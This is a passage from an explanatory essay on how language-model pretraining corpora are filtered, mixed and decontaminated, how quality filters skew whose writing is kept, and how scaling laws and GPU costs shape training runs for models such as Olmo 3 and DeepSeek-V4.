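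FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Its developers had the language model Llama 3 grade pages, then trained a classifier to reproduce the grades. Requiring a grade of at least 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, while requiring at least 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, about four times as many.

The choice of definition affects what the model can do. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared a model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with one trained on the same amount of DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on school and science questions. The DCLM model did better on two tests of everyday common sense, which the paper attributes to DCLM's more varied and conversational writing. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better result on most of the tests. Discarding too much text with a quality filter can also make a model worse at its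 tasks, as happened in a 2021 experiment cited by Lucy and colleagues.

Dolma 3 sets how often a web page appears in the mix by its quality within its topic, instead of applying a single threshold. A second classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics, and the team divides each topic into 20 bands by quality score, which makes 480 groups. A page about cars is therefore ranked against other pages about cars, not against physics explainers. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the mix drops the lowest 40% and uses the top 5% seven times. They found that, when selecting 250 billion tokens from a trillion, including several copies of the top 5% worked better than taking the best quarter once.

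### Removing test questions

Benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers end up on web pages. If a model trains on them, its score partly measures memory. To prevent this, developers usually search the corpus for long runs of words that also occur in a test, although this can miss paraphrases and translations. The Olmo 3 team built a tool for this and applied it to the midtraining mix.

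Test questions that leak into the training data can go unnoticed until much later. Ettinger and colleagues cite reinforcement learning experiments in which spurious rewards improved a model as much as correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions and needed little help to produce the answers. Benchmarks can mislead developers even without a leak, because a team that keeps whatever data raises its scores will gradually fit the corpus to those tests. The Olmo 3 team therefore kept four benchmarks out of its development decisions and used them only as a check.

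### Setting the mix

Training a full-size model on every possible data mix would cost far too much, so Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens mixed in different proportions. They used the results to fit an equation that predicts performance on each task from the proportions, then looked for the mix with the best predicted average.

The supply of code limits its share of the mix. The pool has 137 billion tokens of code, so four passes would give 548 billion, or about 9% of the mix. A mix with 20% code would have to repeat it almost nine times, and the team avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times.

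The best mix for web text contained far more science and software than the web does. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, training on this mix instead of the web's natural proportions lowered the bits per byte of correct answers by an average of 0.056. Results got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, by at most 0.035.

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) argues that the trial mixes usually used in these small experiments are too similar to one another to reveal what each domain contributes. It proposes filling randomly chosen domains to the maximum and leaving the others out. Both approaches predicted the small models' results well with 24 domains, but with 288, predictions from the usual mixes had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual ranking, even after training 1,024 small models. The new method led to accuracy 11% higher on average than the best earlier one. Dolma 3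 used 24 topics for its web text, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to that part of the work.

The tests a developer optimises for matter more. When Baniecki and colleagues chose a mix for HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, the topics that reached their maximum were health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. Ettinger and colleagues, who measured many maths and coding tasks, ended up with a mix that favoured science and software. Benchmarks therefore influence whose writing a model trains on, even though nobody chose them for that purpose.

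### Converting tokens to bytes, and what developers disclose

The last step is to tokenize the text and pack it into windows. Cutting a document at the edge of a window separates its later part from the title and opening, which often contain the best clues about who wrote it and when. *DeepSeek-V4* describes packing documents to cut as few as possible.

The Dolma 3 mix of 5.93 trillion tokens comes to roughly 23.7 terabytes at four bytes per token. The web pool averages about 4.5 bytes per token (36.5 trillion bytes for 8.14 trillion tokens), and at that rate the mix would be nearer 27 terabytes. Other languages and code have different ratios. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 1.2 terabytes at four bytes per token.

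| Model | Tokens | Size at 4 bytes per token | What the developer discloses about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion in the mix | 23.7 TB | Named sources, the text itself and the processing code |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 128 TB | Broad categories and some filtering principles |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 132 TB | The same |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion, including images | 157.5 TB for the text-only part | The same, plus a 7:1 ratio of text-only to multimodal tokens |

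These figures count the tokens used in training, and some of the text may be counted more than once. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' parameters but says little about the text it trained them on. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that the V4 report names no specific datasets or licence sources. Companies that keep their models closed often reveal less. Lucy and colleagues found that some descriptions of data filtering were too vague to reproduce and others were missing, and cited a 2023 OpenAI report as an example. Without knowing the sources, filters and proportions, outsiders can't tell whose writing a model has learned from or check whether the training text included test questions.

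### The limited supply of human text

Dolma 3 gives an idea of how much public writing there is. After processing 104 crawls, Ettinger and colleagues had 8.14 trillion tokens of English web text, including everything their quality classifier ranked low. Academic PDFs added less than a trillion. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on about 39 trillion text-only tokens. To reach that number with only the Dolma 3 pool, a developer would have to use all of it a little over four times, or about seven times after dropping the worst 40%, and seven is the most that Ettinger and colleagues allow for their best pages.

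People have written more text than this. FineWeb gets 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl with looser deduplication, and DeepSeek also collects other languages, long documents and newer code. Private messages would add much more, but public crawlers can't reach them. Good text on a particular subject is the most limited, as with the 34 billion tokens of maths pages.

Repeating text is the simplest response. A second or third pass still helps, but the benefit falls quickly after a few passes. Developers disagree about how many to allow. Baniecki and colleagues list one mixing method that allows up to four passes, another that allows only one, and a third that lets a domain take up to 15 times its natural share.

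Another response is to have a language model rewrite existing text or produce new text. Ettinger and colleagues kept such text out of the main stage because question-and-answer data, even when generated, is rarely plentiful enough to matter there. It also affects benchmark scores so strongly that it would confuse comparisons between other sources. They used synthetic text heavily in midtraining, where sources they label synthetic make up about 58% of the 100 billion tokens. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a corpus with about 171 billion tokens of programming questions and answers that a language model wrote from short pieces of code. The corpus also has about 20 billion tokens of such questions and answers written by people on Stack Exchange.

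### What machine-written text does to the record of speakers

Some machine-written text gets into a corpus by accident. Dolma 3's crawls run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and its deduplication keeps the most recent of several near-copies. A quality classifier trained on chatbot answers may also score machine-written pages higher, since they resemble its examples of good text.

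For V4, DeepSeek filtered out automatically generated and templated pages to reduce the risk of *model collapse*, in which models trained on other models' output lose the rarer kinds of text. For V4.1-Flash, it also removed output from weaker models and poor machine translations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls such text "implicit duplication" because it mostly rewords information the corpus already contains, and warns that it may do harm over a long training run.

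Machine-written text can also weaken the link between how people write and who they are. A real reply about a droning Golf contains a price because somebody paid it, but the pound sign and price in a generated reply may have no connection to any British garage. Suppose that 60% of real replies of some kind mention a price under £300, compared with 30% of generated ones. If a tenth of the replies are generated and the model can't tell them apart, its best estimate of the chance that a reply mentions such a price is 57%. The error of three percentage points is small, but it grows with the generated share. If the model can recognise generated text, it can treat it as the work of one more kind of writer and keep its predictions about people largely intact.

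Deliberate rewriting has a clearer effect on how much of the writer remains in the text. One of Olmo 3's midtraining sources, Reddit To Flashcards, consists of synthetic questions and answers made from Reddit material. A flashcard can preserve the fact that a bad wheel bearing sounds like a gearbox fault, but it will probably leave out the car owner who discovered this.

### Whose writing gets in

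The people whose writing ends up in a corpus are not a representative sample of everyone who writes. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the English version of C4 heavily overrepresents Wikipedia, patents and American news, and most of its documents date from after 2011. GPT-2's developers collected web pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three upvotes. In an open copy of that corpus, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents.

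Filters change the sample further. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. It learned to distinguish good text, represented by Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, from ordinary text, represented by Common Crawl. The researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

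Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. Doubling local house prices raised a school's average score by one percentage point, and so did having 17 percentage points more adults with degrees. But the effects add up. By the researchers' figures, a school in a fully urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 12 points higher than a school of the same size in a fully rural area where 20% have degrees and homes cost $100,000.

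Subject matter affected the score more. Among opinion pieces, an article about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, which is a drawback if the model is supposed to learn about speakers. The scores were also a poor measure of quality in any ordinary sense. The classifier gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores and rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction.

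The demographic variables explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the researchers knew where each newspaper came from but not who had written each article. Lucy and colleagues had website owners' descriptions of themselves. When they used a classifier like GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and estate agents lost 23%. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' pages remained. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower, but a country's wealth made no significant difference.

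A set of simple rules developed for DeepMind's Gopher model removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', because company pages tend to be short and repetitive. The researchers had expected filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors. Personal blogs did well under these rules, but a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia links to removed a larger share of them than of any other topic. A developer could therefore keep more of ordinary people's writing just by changing the pages the classifier is trained on.

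Both studies tested older filters one at a time, whereas a real corpus goes through several in a row. Newer filters also work differently. Some of the 16 evaluated in *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining corpora, use a large language model to grade the text directly. Dolma 3's classifier learned from questions and answers, which often address the reader as "you", so the penalty for first- and second-person writing may not apply to it. Its main bias is more likely to be towards people who explain things.

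### Which traces of the author survive

Web pages sometimes identify their authors with a byline, an email address or a forum handle. Text extraction will probably keep a byline inside the article, but it may remove a handle in a sidebar along with the menus, depending on the extractor. Deduplication can also separate a text from its author, since the remaining copy may be a later repost on another site. Short sign-offs survive the removal of repeated passages because they fall below the 500-byte limit, unless they sit between two longer repeated passages.

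Contact details often remain in the text as well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that widely used corpora contain email and IP addresses. Some developers now filter out personal data. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes filtering for personal data, consent and toxicity. Removing personal data protects the people concerned, but it may also remove some of the clearest evidence of who wrote what.

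When filtering PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues first tried to detect personal information alone, but found that they also had to consider the type of document. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, but the paper's author meant to publish them. The team therefore used two language models to check each document for personal information and identify its type. They removed documents that contained personal information and were of a type not meant for the public, which made up 4.9% of the collection. Most names and workplaces of academic authors stayed in.

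Cleaning a transcript can remove every label that shows who is speaking. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025), a project on training small models with little data, used transcripts of parents talking with children. The researchers deleted the speaker tags, such as the one for the mother, and every utterance of fewer than seven words. A model trained on the result has to infer from the words alone whether a parent or a child is talking.

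The page's web address would also help identify the writer, but it is normally stored separately from the text, so the model sees it only if developers add it as a label. Most of these losses affect labels attached to a text, but the pound sign, the 2009 Golf and the advice to use an independent garage are in the body of the forum reply, so they remain if the reply is kept.

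## Choosing the model's size and the number of training tokens

Once the corpus is ready, the developer must choose how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens to train it on. A larger model does more arithmetic on every token, so with a fixed amount of computing, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens.

### Counting the computation

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about 4, because backpropagation computes two sets of derivatives at each layer. One set is for the layer's parameters, which the optimizer needs, and the other is for the layer's inputs, which backpropagation passes to the layer before. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, training therefore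 takes about

$$C\approx 6ND$$

Training a language model takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate to compare models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula leaves out the comparisons between positions in attention, which require arithmetic but use no parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, these comparisons would add about 8% for a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a window of 8,192 tokens. With a window of about 65,000 tokens, they would add about 60%. The formula's estimate is therefore good for the main stage of pretraining but can be far too low for long-context extension, unless most layers attend only to nearby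 tokens.

In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ in this formula is the number of parameters that act on each token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every parameter acted on every token, the same run would take 33 times as much compute.

The loss of a mixture-of-experts model is harder to predict than an ordinary model's, because parameters that are not used for one token are useful for others. DeepSeek's model had 673 training tokens per active parameter but only 21 per parameter overall, and rules of thumb from ordinary models don't show which ratio matters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work in which adding experts helped less as models grew. They suspect that this work underestimated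 the benefit because it trained every model on the same number of tokens.

### A formula for the loss

As with the data mix, developers train many small models and extrapolate from the results. The formula they fit is called a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and modelled the final loss by adding two penalties to a fixed floor:

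$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted this formula to 240 of the runs and got the values below.

| Constant | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.8172 | The floor in nats per token, which should correspond to the entropy of the text |
| $A$ | 482.01 | Sets the size of the penalty for having too few parameters |
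| $\alpha$ | 0.3478 | How fast that penalty shrinks as the model grows |
| $B$ | 2085.43 | Sets the size of the penalty for training on too few tokens |
| $\beta$ | 0.3658 | How fast that penalty shrinks as the training text grows |

With these values, doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by 21%, and doubling the tokens shrinks the third by 22%. Halving both terms takes about 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens, and therefore about 49 times as much computation.

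The constants depend on the text, the tokenizer and the network's design. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Merrill, Li and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with layers that carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward. The new model reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens.

The best split of a budget $C$ gives the lowest loss while keeping $6ND=C$. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens, which leaves the computation almost unchanged. The second term shrinks by about $\alpha$% and the third grows by about $\beta$%. At the best split, these two changes cancel out:

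$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Substituting $D=C/(6N)$ and solving gives

$$N=G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, both $N$ and $D$ would grow with the square root of the computation budget. With a hundred times the computation, the model would be ten times as large and trained on ten times as many tokens. The fitted values give exponents of 0.513 for parameters and 0.487 for tokens, both close to the square root's 0.5.

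### Why the early estimates disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had reached a very different answer in 2020. They estimated that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the training data only as $C^{0.27}$. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the budget should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Following this estimate and GPT-3's example, developers built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, for instance, had 280 billion parameters.

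Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, varied the model size within each of nine fixed computation budgets, and fitted the three-term formula. These methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same computation as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison involves only one pair of large runs, but Chinchilla also did better on nearly every other test.

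Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all their models and included losses from partway through training, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses would have been lower if the schedule had ended there. This made shorter runs look worse than they should have, and Hoffmann and colleagues say it contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

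Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger budgets. His team left token embeddings out of the parameter count, which matters most for small models. In the main experiment of *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), embeddings make up 53% of the parameters in the smallest model and 15% in the largest.

The 2022 paper's fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while its other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the positions and colours of the points in one of the paper's charts, and found two errors. The paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team later confirmed the other error, which was that the fitting software stopped too early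 because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which supports the original advice.

Researchers still disagree about the form of the equation. An additive formula, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. Kaplan's formula let the effect of each depend on the other, and *Skaling* (2026) returns to that idea. In one comparison, *Skaling*'s formula had about a third of the additive formula's error when extrapolating to other model sizes, and less than half when extrapolating to other amounts of text. The two formulas had nearly equal errors at the farthest extrapolation in that comparison, but *Skaling*'s did much better in another.

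### Spending 10²⁴ FLOP

At 20 tokens per parameter, $C=6N\times 20N=120N^2$. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore enough to train a model with $\sqrt{10^{24}/120}$, or about 91 billion, parameters on 1.83 trillion tokens. The main stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used almost the same amount of computation but about 172 tokens per parameter. The predicted losses below use the refitted constants.

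| | 20 tokens per parameter | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 91 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.83 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Training computation | 1.00 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Penalty for too few parameters | 0.074 nats | 0.107 nats |
| Penalty for too few tokens | 0.068 nats | 0.046 nats |
| Predicted loss | 1.960 nats | 1.970 nats |
| Computation per token in use | 183 billion FLOP | 64 billion FLOP |

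These losses illustrate the trade-off but don't predict Olmo 3's actual loss, because the constants come from much smaller models trained on different text. They also show how flat the curve is near its lowest point. A model with about a third of the parameters has a predicted loss only 0.01 nats higher, although its training took slightly more computation.

In return, the smaller model takes much less compute to use. Generating or reading a token requires only a forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect heavy use have reason to train a smaller model on more tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter.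 The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on nearly 900.

The same constants give a rough estimate of how many tokens the 32-billion-parameter model must process before its smaller size saves compute overall. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with about 75 billion parameters would reach the same predicted loss with 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training. The smaller model takes about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP more to train, but uses 87 billion fewer FLOP for each token it later processes. Its total compute falls below the larger model's after about 4.3 trillion tokens, which a million users would reach in a year at 12,000 tokens a day each. A research model with few users might never process that many tokens, but the smaller model would still need less than half the memory of the larger one.

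### Repeating the data

Training a small model for longer takes more text, and good text is limited, so developers repeat some of it. Each full pass over the data is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 400 models and found that up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as the same total amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

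To account for repetition, they replaced $D$ in the scaling law with an effective number of tokens:

$$D'=U\left[1+R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of epochs after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs count as $3.7U$ fresh tokens and 16 epochs as $10.5U$. However often the text repeats, it never counts as more than $16U$ fresh tokens.

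In this formula extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. In practice, memorisation raises the loss on new text after too many epochs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as fresh and add a penalty for this overfitting. In a simple version, the penalty is

$$P\,R\left(\frac{N}{U}\right)^{\kappa}$$

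where $P$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. It grows with each repetition, and it is larger when the model has many parameters for each unique token.

Lovelace's team tested the competing formulas by training a model at the size and number of epochs each one gave for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the model had a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff's version gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and the model had a perplexity of 19.3. The new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and the model had the best perplexity, 17.7.

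Larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of unique text is fixed, but not necessarily when it grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to the model's size, the best number for web text stayed near 4 at every size. Earlier studies seemed to contradict one another partly because they held different quantities fixed.

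Chai and Xiong also measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87% to 102% as much. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after about

$$2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

epochs. At Olmo 3's 172 tokens per parameter, this comes to about nine epochs, although the models behind the formula had at most 361 million parameters. Olmo 3 also repeated only part of its text, and by different amounts. In the experiments, partial repetition did less damage than the results for whole corpora implied, but it was always worse than fresh text from the same source. A developer choosing between a good page for the seventh time and a bad page for the first faces a different comparison, which these experiments don't cover.

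The effect of repeating data also depends on the kind of text and the order of the repeats. Code tolerated less repetition than prose. Showing the model each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a large increase that developers can easily avoid.

### When computing power outgrows the supply of text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year. They asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce and computing power unlimited. When they trained models on 200 million tokens with ordinary settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss. Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual value, prevented this, and the loss kept falling as models grew.

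They lowered the loss further with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that make each prediction jointly. The best loss with ordinary settings was 3.75 nats. They extrapolated that stronger weight decay would lower it to 3.43 with an infinitely large model, and that an ensemble of infinitely many such models would reach 3.17. A developer using ordinary settings would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the loss expected from ordinary settings with 3.75 times as much text.

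An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as a single model, but a smaller model can learn from its output. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. In this case, training on machine-written text lowered the loss on human text, provided that the training data still included the original text.

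Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) present the newest recipe in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They found that the best weight decay rises with model size and with the number of epochs, by about 58% each time the epochs double. On 100 million tokens, the recipe from Lovelace's team reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more computation would have raised the loss. The new recipe reached 3.27 nats with the same computation and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

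These results make it likely that models can learn more from scarce text than the early scaling laws implied, but the experiments are tiny. Kim's team used at most 1.6 billion tokens for pretraining from scratch, less than a three-thousandth of the tokens in Olmo 3's main stage. Their prediction that the savings persist with more text is an extrapolation. Ensembles and stronger weight decay also matter most when a model has many parameters per unique token, and a small model trained on trillions of tokens has very few.

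### What a loss forecast leaves out

A scaling law predicts the average loss over all tokens, which is a better guide to a model's general ability than to any particular skill. In Kim's experiments, models with a lower loss also made fewer mistakes on average on three benchmarks that the team didn't look at until the end of the project. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. In Lovelace's comparison, the 950-million-parameter model had a better perplexity than the 700-million-parameter model but was slightly worse at predicting the text of benchmark tasks.

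The hybrid version of Olmo 3 is a larger example. At the end of the main pretraining stage, it had a lower loss on web text than the original but scored lower on code (17.1 vs. 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 vs. 68.5). After midtraining, it scored higher than the original on both. A forecast of its pretraining loss would not have shown the lower scores or the later recovery.

The formula also doesn't separate tokens that depend on the speaker from tokens that depend on grammar or facts. The difference of 0.01 nats per token between the two models in the example above could come from a tiny improvement on every token, or entirely from one token in 200, if the better model gave each of those tokens a probability of 37% instead of 5%. If those tokens were like the price in the Golf owner's reply, the better model might be much better at inferring who was writing. To find out, researchers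 have to measure the loss on text whose authors they know something about, or test the model's knowledge of speakers directly.

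## Costing the run and comparing it with the other stages

The formula $C\approx 6ND$ gives about 10²⁴ FLOP for the main pretraining stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The number of GPU-hours this stage took depended on how quickly the GPUs processed the text and how often they stopped.

### What Olmo 3 cost

Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on NVIDIA H100 processors, each of which handled 1,960 tokens a second. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens take

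$$\frac{5.5\times10^{12}}{1960\times3600}\approx 780{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

As a check, 1,960 tokens a second at 6 FLOP per parameter is 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 38% of an H100's peak speed. The team's utilisation figure of 41% is slightly higher, probably because it includes the attention comparisons that the formula omits.

The actual run took about 25% more. It used 512 GPUs for about 9.5 days and 1,024 for another 35, or about 977,000 GPU-hours in total. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) later audited the energy that went into Olmo 3 and put the same stage at 1.05 million GPU-hours.

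| Basis of the estimate | GPU-hours | Average tokens per second per GPU | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported speed | 779,000 | 1,960 | $1.56 million |
| Reported durations | 977,000 | 1,564 | $1.95 million |
| Later audit | 1,050,000 | 1,455 | $2.10 million |

Crashes and restarts probably explain most of the gap between the first two rows, since Ettinger and colleagues include them in the durations. The two midtraining runs support this explanation. They used the same model and window length, but each lasted only a little over a day, and by the audit's figures they averaged about 1,910 tokens a second per GPU, which is 97% of the reported speed.

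The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain. The audit labels the stage as 6 trillion tokens, while Ettinger and colleagues report stopping at 5.5 trillion. The audit's figure is 7.5% higher, and the full data mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is 7.8% larger than 5.5 trillion, so the audit's figure may cover a pass over the whole mix. But the gap is only three days' work for the full cluster, so rounding in the reported durations could also explain it.

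Training used a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and about 56 days passed between its start and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension took about 47 days ($2.31 million), and post-training took about 9 ($0.44 million). The total would be $2.1 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour and $4.1 million at $3.

This price covers the whole cluster for the whole period. It includes $233,000 for the 117,000 GPU-hours that pretraining didn't use in the first 9.5 days, when it ran on only half the GPUs. It doesn't include salaries or the experiments that produced the recipe, which the team developed on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

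The nine days of post-training also included a lot of repeated runs and waiting. For fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. A full set of preference-training runs took about 18 hours, but an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they had to repeat these stages because there is less theory for predicting which settings will work.

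### Why pretraining costs more than fine-tuning

Pretraining is expensive mainly because it uses so many tokens. Fine-tuning also passes each token forwards and backwards through the model, but each of Olmo 3's fine-tuning runs used only about 22 billion tokens, 1/250 of the number used in pretraining.

Morrison and colleagues give a table of GPU-hours by stage for the final runs of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers.

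| Stage | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 86.3% |
| Midtraining, two runs | 29,058 | 2.4% |
| Long-context extension | 23,497 | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning on examples, two runs | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Preference training | 661 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 7.9% |

Morrison and colleagues group the stages slightly differently. Their "shared base" of 1,120,912 GPU-hours includes the fine-tuning runs, because both the reasoning model and a more direct instruction-following model start from the fine-tuned model. The reasoning model then took another 96,561 GPU-hours, and the instruction model only 7,128. If fine-tuning counts as post-training instead, the three earlier stages took 9.6 times as many GPU-hours as post-training for the reasoning model, and 44 times as many for the instruction model.

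The ratio for the reasoning model may be too high. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1. The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than Morrison and colleagues list for all of the reasoning model's reinforcement learning, so the two accounts don't fully match. Adding it to the audit's figure would roughly double the cost of post-training, but post-training would still cost only about a fifth as much as the earlier stages.

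Pretraining took an even larger share of the compute for DeepSeek-V3, a year before Olmo 3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for extending the context and 5,000 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $5.576 million, of which post-training accounts for about $10,000. The report's cost table leaves out experiments and failed runs, so the total covers only training the model once with an existing recipe.

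### Why reinforcement learning is slow

Reinforcement learning used fewer tokens than fine-tuning in Olmo 3, but five times as many GPU-hours. The model first has to write the answers it will learn from. One group of GPUs, the generator, produces the answers, and another, the trainer, updates the model's parameters based on how the answers scored. Olmo 3's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could be as long as 32,768.

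Unlike pretraining, generation needs a separate pass for every token, and the processors have to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one. Generating many answers together spreads that work across them, but the answers differ in length, and the longest ones delay the next update.

Morrison and colleagues report that generating answers took about eight times as long as the training step that used them. The trainer's GPUs were idle about 75% of the time, even though the engineers were already running generation and training at the same time and filling free places in each batch with new answers. Adding GPUs to the generator did not fully solve the problem.

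Reinforcement learning's share of the total depends heavily on the unit. Training on its 18.7 billion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and generating that many takes another 1.2 × 10²¹. Together, this is less than 0.5% of the FLOP in pretraining, although the true figure is somewhat higher because the formula ignores attention and some generated answers may not have been used in training. Reinforcement learning used 7% as much energy as pretraining and 9% as many GPU-hours. A developer's claim that post-training used more "compute" than pretraining could therefore mean quite different things depending on the unit.

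### Where reinforcement learning approaches or passes pretraining

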